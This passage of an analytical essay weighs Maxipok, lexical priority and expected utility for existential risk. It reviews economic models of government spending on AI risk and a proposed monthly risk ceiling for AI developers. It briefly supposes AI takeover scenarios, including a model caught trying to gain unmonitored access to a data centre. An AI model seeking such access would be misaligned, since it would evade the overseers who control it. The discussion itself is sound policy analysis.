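The main argument for Maxipok rests on how many people could ever live. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would mean that more than 10 trillion people who could have lived never do.

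Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who counts all future lives equally should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology as fast as possible, making it "priority number one, two, three and four". Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than decades. Losing 1 percent of a billion-year future is like starting 10 million years late. He therefore concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

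### Where the priority comes from

Maxipok and lexical priority both rank options by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Under lexical priority that ranking is basic, while Bostrom derives it from expected utility. If the future is worth V, a sacrifice c that lowers the risk by Δ is worthwhile when

Δ · V > c

In the first section's example, V was 125 years of consumption, so giving up 1.61 years was worthwhile only if it removed a risk of at least about 1.3 percent. If V is a billion years, removing a risk of 1.6 in a billion is enough. The required reduction gets smaller as V grows but never reaches zero, whereas under lexical priority any reduction is enough, whatever the value of V.

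Bostrom's own paper shows how much depends on V. Some utilitarians care only about people who are alive now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction is bad because each living person would lose about 40 years of life. Bostrom says they should treat preventing it as a "very important but not completely dominating concern", comparable to fighting poverty and disease.

The answer changes again if some people alive today could live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, because a delay means that more of them die before it happens. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. If enjoying that future is nearly all that matters to people alive today, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.75 percentage points. If all future lives count, a reduction of one ten-millionth of a percentage point is enough to justify the same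 delay.

Maxipok also limits what a society can sacrifice to survive. Permanently giving up nearly everything of value to reduce the risk of extinction would itself be an existential catastrophe. Lexical priority has no such limit unless the definition of ruin includes one.

### Minute cuts in risk

As the first section noted, expected utility becomes fanatical if V is large enough. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread across the stars could support at least 10^52 human lives in digital form. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) quotes his conclusion that, even if this estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (Bostrom's inputs give 10^30 lives, which is ten billion times more than that.) Someone who accepted this reasoning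 would let a billion people die to achieve that reduction.

Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates like these are inflated. He starts with a more cautious estimate by Bostrom, which assumes 10^16 future lives and no settlement of space. On that estimate, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives on average. Later dangers could shrink that figure enormously. If a hazard of 0.1 percent a year persists, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, long enough for about 10^11 lives at today's population. The same cut in risk then saves about 1,000 lives on average. It would still be well worth funding if it cost little, but it would no longer outweigh everything else.

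### Arguments for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria or fund research with a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Most people would save the one person. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. For example, jurors are as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate is 1 in a million. This unreliability is a reason to distrust the intuition that the donor should save the one person, but it doesn't show that people who understood the probabilities better would choose the research.

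*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a better argument. You are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, then a 99.8 percent chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of a percent of its current value. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them your chance of living past tonight is less than one in 10^21.

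Any theory for ranking such gambles has to accept one of three unattractive results:

- Recklessness: this is essentially fanaticism about gains.
- Timidity: a tiny loss of probability can sometimes outweigh any gain, however large.
- Intransitivity: each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

Lexical priority is timid in an extreme form, since someone who put her own survival first would refuse even the first trade.

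Another argument starts from the idea that events nobody can affect should not change a choice. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, explains it with a distant planet. In a small version, you can create one happy life for certain or take a 28 percent chance of creating four. The planet has no happy lives in exactly the cases where your gamble would succeed. Otherwise it has one, two or three, with a 24 percent chance of each. The totals for both places are then:

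| Your choice | 1 life | 2 lives | 3 lives | 4 lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One life for certain | 28% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| The gamble | 24% | 24% | 24% | 28% |

The gamble is clearly better here, because it only moves 4 percent of the probability from the outcome with one life to the outcome with four. If the planet shouldn't affect your choice, the gamble must also be better without the planet. With a longer list of possible populations, the same reasoning shows that a gamble can be better however small its chance of success.

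But fanatics face problems too. Kosonen describes a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, then creates 2^n happy lives, where n is the number of tosses. The expected number of lives is infinite, so a fanatic prefers playing the game to any finite result. If she holds a slightly improved version of the game, she will pay to swap its result, whatever it is, for a fresh round of the ordinary version. Knowing this, she will pay in advance to prevent the swap, and so pays to keep something she already had. Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive.

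### Capping the value

The usual way to avoid fanaticism within expected utility theory is to cap utility, so that beyond some point extra happy lives or years add almost nothing. Suppose a happy life of x years has value x/(x + 100), which never reaches 1. The dying person then accepts five of the devil's trades, which gives her a 99.5 percent chance of 100,000 years. She refuses the sixth, and would refuse it even if the devil offered a trillion years at the same added risk of a tenth of a percent, which is timid but doesn't seem foolish.

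Other drawbacks are harder to accept. Under a cap on total value, the value of a life saved today depends on how many good lives there have been elsewhere, so Wilkinson objects that events in ancient Egypt could affect which charity to support. MacAskill and Assadi add that if the universe already contains a vast number of other beings, anything humans can do is a small change, and a capped scale works much like an uncapped one for small changes. Kosonen points out that a very high cap still leads to choices that look fanatical.

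A cap on utility may also fail to stop people from giving up a lot for minute cuts in extinction risk. Tarsney distinguishes small probabilities from small changes in probability. Work on existential risk nearly always involves small changes in probability, because humanity has a fair chance of surviving whether or not a particular donor helps. Suppose a good future has a utility close to the cap of 1, and extinction has a utility of 0. Saving a person's life adds 10^-10 if extinction follows soon, but almost nothing if the future is wonderful. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent, saving the life is worth 10^-11 on average, so a cut in that risk of more than one in 100 billion is worth more.

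Tarsney also proves that nobody can consistently refuse all such trades. For example, a person might always prefer a certain small improvement to a one in a thousand shift in probability towards a much better outcome. She starts with an outcome of quality 1,001 in each of a thousand equally likely cases. Each step improves every case by 1 but also lowers one case, a different one each time, by 1,001. She accepts every step, but after a thousand steps every case has a quality of 1,000, so she is certain to be worse off than at the start. Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some of these options unranked.

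In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to Beckstead and Thomas by suggesting that people can do without formal decision theory when values are huge, because the theory breaks down there. That is sensible for a figure like 10^52 lives, for which the only evidence is rough physics. It would not justify ignoring a 5 percent risk to people alive today, because the theory works well in that case.

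### Two gambles

Whether lexical priority is more fanatical than expected utility depends on whether a gamble involves giving up other benefits for safety or risking survival to gain them.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 percent, and the future is worth 1,000 if people survive. Decision-makers can lower the risk to 0.9999 percent, but the future will then be worth only 10. The expected value falls from 990 to 9.9. If they give survival lexical priority, they still accept this trade.

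In the jackpot case, people have a future worth 1,000 for certain. They can exchange it for a 0.1 percent chance of a future worth 2 million and a 99.9 percent chance of extinction. The exchange would double the expected value to 2,000, but under lexical priority they would refuse it, however large the prize.

| Rule | The sacrifice | The jackpot |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical priority | accept | refuse |
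| Expected utility, no cap | refuse | accept |
| Expected utility, capped at 10,000 | refuse | refuse |

Most people would want to refuse both, as they would under the capped rule. Without a cap, people would accept a loss of 990 for the same small cut in risk only if the future were worth about a billion. Under lexical priority, the size of the future doesn't matter, so a society with little to look forward to would give up as much as one that could settle a galaxy. Lexical priority is therefore more fanatical than the uncapped rule about avoiding disaster, but it isn't fanatical about pursuing gains.

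Maxipok does not clearly recommend either accepting or refusing the jackpot. Refusing would keep humanity safe but permanently give up a future 2,000 times as good, which might itself count as a drastic loss of potential. If the future worth 1,000 counts as OK, Maxipok favours refusing, even though the utilitarian calculation Bostrom used to support the rule favours accepting.

### Futures in between

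MacAskill and Assadi argue that Maxipok depends on Dichotomy, their name for the assumption that the future will almost certainly be either extremely good or close to worthless, whatever people do now. If that is right, the only important way to help is to raise the chance of an extremely good future. But if many possible futures lie in between, improving the future that survivors get could be just as valuable.

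They divide the effect of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P_x − P_b) · K_b + P_x · (K_x − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if no such catastrophe occurs. Here x is the action, and b is a baseline in which someone wastes the same time or money. The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the future if catastrophe is avoided.

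In their main example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce this risk from 1 percent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5 percent less valuable for ever. If the future is otherwise worth 100, removing the risk adds 1 and the authoritarian control subtracts 5, so the world government makes things worse by 4 in expectation. Under Maxipok, people should create it anyway. Under expected value, they should create it only if the risk it removes is above 5 percent.

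MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy. Bostrom has suggested that many good-enough civilisations would eventually become nearly as good as possible. But an immortal dictator might discover what is good and not care, or avoid finding out. Great wealth might lead people to spend more on their ideals than on themselves, but some would have bad ideals.

A cap on value could also support Dichotomy, since most futures without a catastrophe might then be close to the best possible. The cap would have to be low enough that most of those futures come near it, but high enough that the present world does not.

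The third argument is that the best use of resources is so much better than the others that any future without it is almost worthless. MacAskill and Assadi reply that most *possible* uses of matter are worthless, but that this is little evidence about the likely ones, just as car factories produce cars even though most ways of arranging metal don't. Evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them. MacAskill and Assadi leave the question open.

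Even if the third argument is right, different groups may divide the universe among themselves. If a third of the stars go to people who use them in the best way, the future will have about a third of its potential value, and what people do now could change that share. This is their strongest point against Dichotomy, though it works better for a few large groups than for millions of small ones, whose differences would tend to average out.

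Another defence of Maxipok is that only catastrophes have lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi think people this century are at least as likely to lock in values or institutions as to go extinct. An advanced AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself and check each copy against backups. Settlers might also be able to defend a star system against much stronger attackers, which would make the first division of space permanent. Both are guesses about technology that does not exist yet. But if only extinction had lasting effects, the goal would be to maximise the survival of any civilisation that humans started. That would give little reason to work on AI alignment, because an AI that killed everyone could carry on such a civilisation.

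*Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, proposes spending on "grand challenges", events in which today's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. Preventing catastrophes still qualifies, since cutting existential risk by 0.1 percentage points has about the same effect. Other candidates include legal rights for digital minds, rules for dividing up space, review clauses in major treaties, and keeping any one country or company from controlling advanced AI.

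### Whether the target is Bostrom's principle

To test Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi restate it as the precise claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90 percent of the greatest possible benefit might have to achieve at least 88 percent of the greatest possible reduction in existential risk.

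Defenders of Bostrom can fairly reply that this is much stronger than a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb can have a few counterexamples and still be good, as long as people who follow it usually do better than they would with another rule. MacAskill and Assadi show that some valuable actions do little to reduce existential risk, but not that donors who look for such actions will find them. Maxipok may also be easier to agree on, since the United States and China could both promise not to end the world even if they disagree about what kind of world they want.

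A weaker form of Dichotomy might be enough to support Maxipok as a rule of thumb. Perhaps most permanent changes for the worse would leave the future with less than a tenth of its potential value. Those changes would then count as existential catastrophes, so anyone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them.

The reply works for people who have little idea how their actions will affect the long-term future, but it doesn't help in the world government example, where the decision-maker has estimates for both effects and can see that the rule gives the wrong answer.

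### Survival in a bad world

A rule that counts only survival treats a permanent tyranny as just as good as a free and happy future. Lexical priority is hardly better, because it ranks a worldwide police state with a 4.99 percent risk of extinction above a free society with a 5 percent risk.

Defining ruin as an AI catastrophe does not solve this. If a dictator used AI to rule the world for ever, a human would still be in control, so the outcome would be neither extinction nor a permanent loss of human control. A government that minimised the risk of AI catastrophe could therefore hand all advanced AI to one ruler if that were slightly safer than letting several countries compete.

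Maxipok handles this case better because it counts permanent tyranny as a catastrophe if the loss of potential is drastic. But it treats all catastrophes alike. Suppose one policy has a 90 percent chance of a good future and a 10 percent chance of extinction. Another has a 91 percent chance of a good future and a 9 percent chance of a future in which huge numbers of beings suffer terribly. Under Maxipok, the second policy is better. But if a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and the terrible future −100, the first policy has an expected value of 90 and the second 82. The second has the higher expected value only if the terrible future is worth more than about −11.

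The case for capping value also depends on how bad such futures could be. MacAskill and Assadi think a cap on how good the future can be is much more plausible than a cap on how bad it can be, because ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad. Suppose a happy civilisation in one solar system is already close to the best possible future, while badness keeps growing with the number of victims. Humans or their successors could reach about 10^22 star systems. If the chance that someone will fill them all with suffering is more than about one in 10^22, survival has negative expected value and extinction would be better. MacAskill and Assadi treat this as a problem for using capped value to defend Maxipok. Capping badness as well would avoid this conclusion, but then ten times as many victims could make an already terrible future hardly any worse.

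## What governments should spend on AI risk

A government can avoid most questions about the distant future by counting only the people alive today. Officials can then put a price on those people's risk of dying, as they do for road accidents. Economists who have tried this for AI mostly conclude that governments spend far too little on reducing the risk, and that conclusion is more robust than some of the calculations behind it.

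### What Covid suggests

Jones compares the risk from AI to that of Covid, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. In response to Covid, Americans cut back so much on economic activity that the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones argues that a similar sacrifice could make sense.

The episode shows that a rich country will give up a lot of income when people are frightened but, as Jones admits, it doesn't show that 4 percent was the right amount. He and two colleagues earlier calculated that avoiding the pandemic altogether would have been worth 28 percent of GDP, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent. It is also unclear how much safety the 4 percent bought, since the 0.3 percent still died.

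A simpler argument uses the value of a statistical life. If that value is $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, $100,000 is roughly 6 to 12 percent of income a year. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and nobody knows how to do that.

### Jones's model

Jones therefore builds a model in which spending removes only part of the risk. People have an income y for a period of T years and spend x of it on safety. At the end of the period the catastrophe either happens or never will. They maximise

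u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV

where u is the welfare they get from consumption, V is the value of the rest of their lives, β discounts it, and δ(x) is the risk of extinction:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 · exp(−αx)

Here δ0 is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, the period is ten years, δ0 is 1 percent and φ is one half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. A life is worth 180 years of consumption, or about 122 after the adjustments described in the first section.

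With these numbers, Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best budget falls to 5.9 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including starting risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of them and zero in 33 percent. These figures exclude future generations. Including one the size of today's population raises the baseline budget to 29.5 percent.

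### A problem with the units

These budgets look too high even by Jones's value of life, which is 122 years. In the March 2025 version of his paper, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. That spending lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth 0.33 percent of 122 years, or about 0.4 years. People would pay about four times what the extra safety is worth to them.

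The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. When Jones works out how much safety the money buys, an income of 1 means ten years of GDP. When he values a life at 180 years of consumption, it means one year. Lives therefore count ten times too much relative to spending. In his equation for the best budget, dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so his baseline results are correct for risks ten times as large:

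| Risk with no spending | Jones's budget (share of GDP a year) | With matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | – | 8.3% |
| 10% | – | 15.8% |
| 20% | – | 23.2% |

With matching units, spending is worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4 percent, and the best amount to spend would be zero in most of Jones's simulated cases. But many people think the risk is higher than he assumed. A 5 percent risk, the median AI researcher's answer, would justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP, about twice the loss from Covid, every year for a decade. How effective the spending is matters just as much. If spending a year's GDP would remove 99 percent of the removable risk instead of half, even a 1 percent starting risk would justify spending about 2 percent of GDP a year.

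### The same model under survival-first rules

Suppose the starting risk is 10 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. Maximizing expected utility means spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 6.7 percent. Under lexical priority, society spends everything above subsistence. If that is 80 percent of income, as in the first section's example, the risk falls to 5.02 percent, but the additional sacrifice is about nineteen times the value of the additional safety.

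Under a chance constraint, the budget depends on the limit in an awkward way:

| Limit on the risk | Share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 9% | 3% |
| 6% | 23% |
| 5.1% | 56% |
| 5% or less | no permitted option |

If a legislature set the limit at 5 percent because it is a round number, the limit would be impossible to meet. Even a limit of 5.1 percent would require committing more than half the economy.

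### How much risk is worth taking for growth

Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much to spend on making it safe. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether society should build it. They consider transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. With it, consumption might grow by 30 percent a year, unless the AI has the wrong goals and kills everyone at once. If W0 is total welfare without the AI and WA is total welfare with a safe one, the largest acceptable probability of extinction is

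p = 1 − W0/WA

The acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At θ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and a planner who discounts the future by 3 percent a year would accept a 45 percent risk. The same planner would accept only 0.28 percent at the baseline value of θ = 1.5, and 0.001 percent at θ = 2. When θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and faster growth just gets people closer to it sooner. A chance constraint that caps extinction risk at 1 percent is therefore much too strict if θ is 1 and too lax if it is 1.5, while lexical priority rules out the AI at all three values.

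The very low figures also require assuming that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be barely worth living. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, that minimum is one dollar a year. At θ = 1.5, people are then within half a percent of the model's welfare ceiling, and cutting everyone's consumption by 99 percent would lower their welfare by only about 4 percent, which is hard to believe. If people consume 100 times the minimum instead, the formula gives an acceptable risk of 6.2 percent.

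Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay for a guarantee that the AI is safe, this time using θ = 1. To remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year forever. They would still give up at least 10 percent to remove a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent risk of extinction 50 years later. The 87.5 percent cut is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption in this scenario grows by 30 percent a year, so the cut leaves people only about seven years behind. No government can buy a guarantee, so these figures are upper limits on a budget, not recommendations.

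### A case for spending more

A more modest calculation is probably more useful to governments. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley combine published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. That gives the average American a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

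They propose a ten-year package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion, and judge that it would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. On average, this would save 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years. This exceeds the package's cost even though the calculation counts only American lives. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

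Most of that money would go to preventing pandemics. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion over the decade, or about 0.003 percent of GDP a year. At the same cautious prices, the AI spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 65,000. A reduction of that size from safety research is much more plausible than the reductions needed to justify the budgets in Jones's model.

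Shulman and Thornley also give examples of extreme sacrifices the argument from future generations could require: paying researchers to leave risky fields, building sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and covering the cost with higher taxes and cuts to pensions, medical care and the arts. They think the public would vote out any government that tried this, and that there are moral objections to imposing it on people anyway. The extra spending would also add little safety, because the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

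Their alternative is to persuade people to care more about the future and then let governments spend what citizens are willing to pay. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild. Under lexical priority, by contrast, the required sacrifice is the same whether citizens would give $5 or nothing.

### Actual spending

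The available totals are old. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, based on an estimate for 2020. Growiec and Prettner cite about $50 million for the same year, and about 400 people working on AI alignment in 2022. Spending and headcount must both have grown since. But even if spending had grown a hundredfold from $50 million, it would be $5 billion a year, or about 0.02 percent of American GDP.

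These totals also leave out some of the cost of safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, note that safety regulation has a cost when it stops a society from using a profitable technology. A government that delays a valuable AI system by a year may spend almost nothing from its own budget and still impose a large cost.

### When expected utility has no limit

All these models assume that the loss from a catastrophe is finite. Without that assumption, maximizing expected utility can require as much spending as lexical priority does. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind about climate change, which he called the dismal theorem.

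Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. Half of all disasters cut consumption to half its present level, a quarter cut it to a quarter, an eighth cut it to an eighth, and so on without end. Let welfare be −1/c, where c is consumption as a fraction of its present level. The first kind of disaster contributes 0.001 × 1/2 × (−2) = −0.001 to expected welfare. The second contributes 0.001 × 1/4 × (−4), which is also −0.001, and so does every other kind. There are infinitely many kinds, so expected welfare is minus infinity. It would still be minus infinity if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion.

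Weitzman's model produces extreme losses without such a strange list of disasters. It assumes that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, but that people have to estimate its spread from limited data. Allowing for errors in that estimate gives the distribution a "fat tail", which means extreme outcomes are more likely. As losses get larger, their probability falls too slowly to offset how bad they are. In theory, society should then give up any amount of consumption today to be sure of a little more in the future.

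Expected utility cannot rank two policies that both have an expected welfare of minus infinity. In this respect it is worse than lexical priority, which at least picks the safer one.

The remedy is to put a floor under welfare. In the example, if nothing can be worse than a thousandth of today's consumption, the disasters contribute about −0.011 in total, and avoiding them is worth about 1 percent of income. With a floor at a millionth, they contribute −0.021. Weitzman suggested using the value of a statistical life to set the floor. *Expected utility and catastrophic consumption risk* (2016) gives general conditions on the utility function that keep the results finite even with fat tails.

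Even if every disaster has a finite loss, one with a negligible probability can dominate a decision if losses can keep growing as probabilities shrink. Buchholz and Schymura (2010), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, call this a tyranny of catastrophic risk. If welfare is −1/c, where c is consumption, a society would give up half its income to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of being left with a ten-thousandth of it. It would also give up half to avoid a one in a million chance of being left with a millionth. If welfare is instead the square root of consumption, which cannot fall below zero, the society would pay only two millionths of its income to avoid a one in a million chance of losing everything.

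Buchholz and Schymura dislike both answers. They think people would have to be implausibly tolerant of risk to escape the tyranny, and that it is also wrong for a catastrophe to stop mattering as its probability approaches zero. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) make only the second complaint. They observe that, judging by expected values, we should do nothing about asteroids that could wipe out humanity. They propose a survival-first rule instead, which maximises expected utility with a restriction on the worst outcome.

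For extinction, the second complaint seems weak. It is reasonable to do very little about a very unlikely event if the effort is proportionate to the risk. The tyranny is also easier to avoid than in climate economics, because extinction is a single outcome and can be given one finite value. But the tyranny returns if that value includes every possible future person, or if there is no limit to how bad an AI catastrophe can get.

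### Several catastrophes, one budget

Even if the loss from an AI catastrophe is finite, a government cannot set its AI budget without considering the other catastrophes it might pay to prevent. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that it can be worth preventing each of several catastrophes on its own but not all of them together, because paying to prevent one makes society poorer, so the next expense is a greater sacrifice.

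Suppose AI, pandemics and nuclear war each carry an independent 0.5 percent risk of extinction, and removing any one of them costs 25 percent of a year's income. As in the first section's example, the future is worth 125 years of consumption, and spending a share s of income is a loss equivalent to −ln(1 − s) years of consumption.

| Risks removed | Total spending | Cost of the last one (years) | Benefit of the last one (years) |
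|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Each project easily passes on its own, but society should fund only two. Under lexical priority, it would fund all three. A 1 percent limit on the total risk requires funding only one, since the remaining two risks add up to just under 1 percent. If each ministry applied a 1 percent limit to its own catastrophe, none would fund its project.

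Measures against the same catastrophe also reduce each other's benefits. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25. The same would apply to AI if one measure made dangerous systems rarer and another made them easier to stop. An agency that added up the separate benefits would overestimate its programme's total benefit.

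### Standing still is risky too

A government that puts survival first in its budget also has to identify the safest policy, which is not always to stop technological progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk from transition risk. State risk comes from existing technology, such as nuclear weapons, and continues for as long as society remains at that level of technology. Transition risk comes from developing new technology.

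If all risk is state risk, slow progress is dangerous. Suppose society needs 50 years to get past a stage that carries a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 10 percent, or about 5 percent if society moves twice as fast. If society stops halfway, the yearly risk never ends and catastrophe is eventually certain.

Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety, because as they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In one simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the yearly risk starts at 0.1 percent today, rises for about 25 years and then falls towards zero as society gives up more consumption for safety. The chance of surviving for ever is about 65 percent, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. If the risk instead stayed at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of having survived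 would drop below 65 percent after about 430 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of these numbers for illustration, so the simulation shows how growth could help but doesn't predict by how much.

Transition risk, by contrast, comes from developing new technologies. If each technology carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, developing it sooner doesn't change that risk, and never developing it is safest. If trying many things at once adds to the risk, faster development increases it. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

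This is a good argument against halting technology in general but a weak one for speeding up AI, because most of the feared danger from AI is transition risk, which comes from building systems that do not exist yet. The 2024 version also assumes that policy responds well to danger, and it states that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. A government could slow the most dangerous AI projects while vaccines and other technologies keep improving.

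Delaying AI still carries some risk, because it prolongs exposure to other dangers that safe AI could remove. Suppose those dangers add up to 0.1 percent a year and safe AI would remove them all, an assumption that favors developing AI sooner. A ten-year pause then adds about 1 percentage point of risk, so it improves the odds of survival only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than that. If survival is all that matters, anyone who thinks a pause would lower the risk from AI from 10 to 5 percent should support it. Anyone who puts that risk at 0.5 percent without a pause should not, because even eliminating it would not offset the added risk.

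### Where high spending becomes fanatical

A government can check a proposed budget by calculating how much risk the spending would have to remove to be worthwhile. The table below assumes that the money is spent over ten years, that a life is worth 120 years of consumption and that each halving of consumption hurts equally. It ignores future generations.

| Share of income spent each year | Cost in years of consumption | Risk it must remove |
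|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.08 percentage points |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| 80% | 16.1 | 13.4 |

If the risk of AI catastrophe is 5 percent, spending 1 percent of income is sensible as long as it removes at least a sixtieth of the risk. Spending 10 percent would have to remove almost a fifth of the risk, which is possible, but nobody has the evidence for it yet. Spending half cannot be justified, because even eliminating the risk would not be worth that much. If the risk is 0.01 percent, spending even 1 percent cannot be justified, for the same reason. Demanding either of these unjustified sacrifices is fanatical unless future generations count for a great deal.

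The table depends only on how much of the risk the money removes, not on who is right about the risk, and how much the money removes will change with the size of the field. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. Divided among the 400 or so people who worked on alignment in 2022, that would have been more than $700 million each, and most of it would have achieved nothing. A government that wants to spend on that scale has to train researchers and build institutions first, and can use the early years to measure whether the spending reduces the risk.

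## Risk ceilings for AI developers

A government can also reduce the risk from AI by restricting the few companies that build the most advanced systems. A risk ceiling is a chance constraint on such a company. It caps the probability that the company causes a catastrophe in a given period, and lets the company decide how to stay below the cap.

### One percent a month

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggested a risk ceiling as one of four ways to slow AI development in the United States. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much existential risk each company will cause in a coming period. The government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

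In the group's worked example, three companies compete during an 18-month "takeoff", which starts with an AI that fully automates coding and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. If each company runs a 1 percent risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe over those 54 company-months is

1 − 0.99^54 = 42 percent

The group supposed that development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the United States, acting alone, could cut this to around 40 percent while staying ahead of China. Spreading that 40 percent over three companies and 18 months gives a limit of roughly 1 percent per company per month. The limit therefore depends on what the group thinks one country could achieve. The group would tighten it if China regulated too and loosen it if China sped up.

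One weakness of this arithmetic is that it uses the length of a full-speed takeoff, although the ceiling is supposed to slow the companies down. If takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18, a steady risk of 1 percent a month from each company adds up to 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, each company would have to average 0.57 percent a month. A company could also claim two allowances by dividing itself in two, which is the splitting problem again.

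The AI Futures Project calls its own limit of 1 percent a month "enormously high" and compares it with aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic fault. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, which is nearly 14,000 times as high, and the outcome would be far worse. The group accepts this limit because getting the risk down even to 1 percent may be extremely hard while AI is changing so fast. Companies would need plans for events such as a training run that produces a more capable model than anyone expected, or a model caught trying to get unmonitored access to a data centre. The assessors would also have to be confident that the companies would follow those plans.

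If the only alternative is a 75 percent risk, cost-benefit reasoning also supports a ceiling that lowers the total risk to 40 percent, but it does not support ignoring the risk below the ceiling. Suppose a company's risk for the coming month is 0.9 percent, and it could halve that by spending $1 billion. At $10 million per life, the reduction is worth $45,000 to each American, or about $15 trillion in total. The company already complies with the ceiling, so the ceiling gives it no reason to spend the money.

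### A ceiling and a deadline

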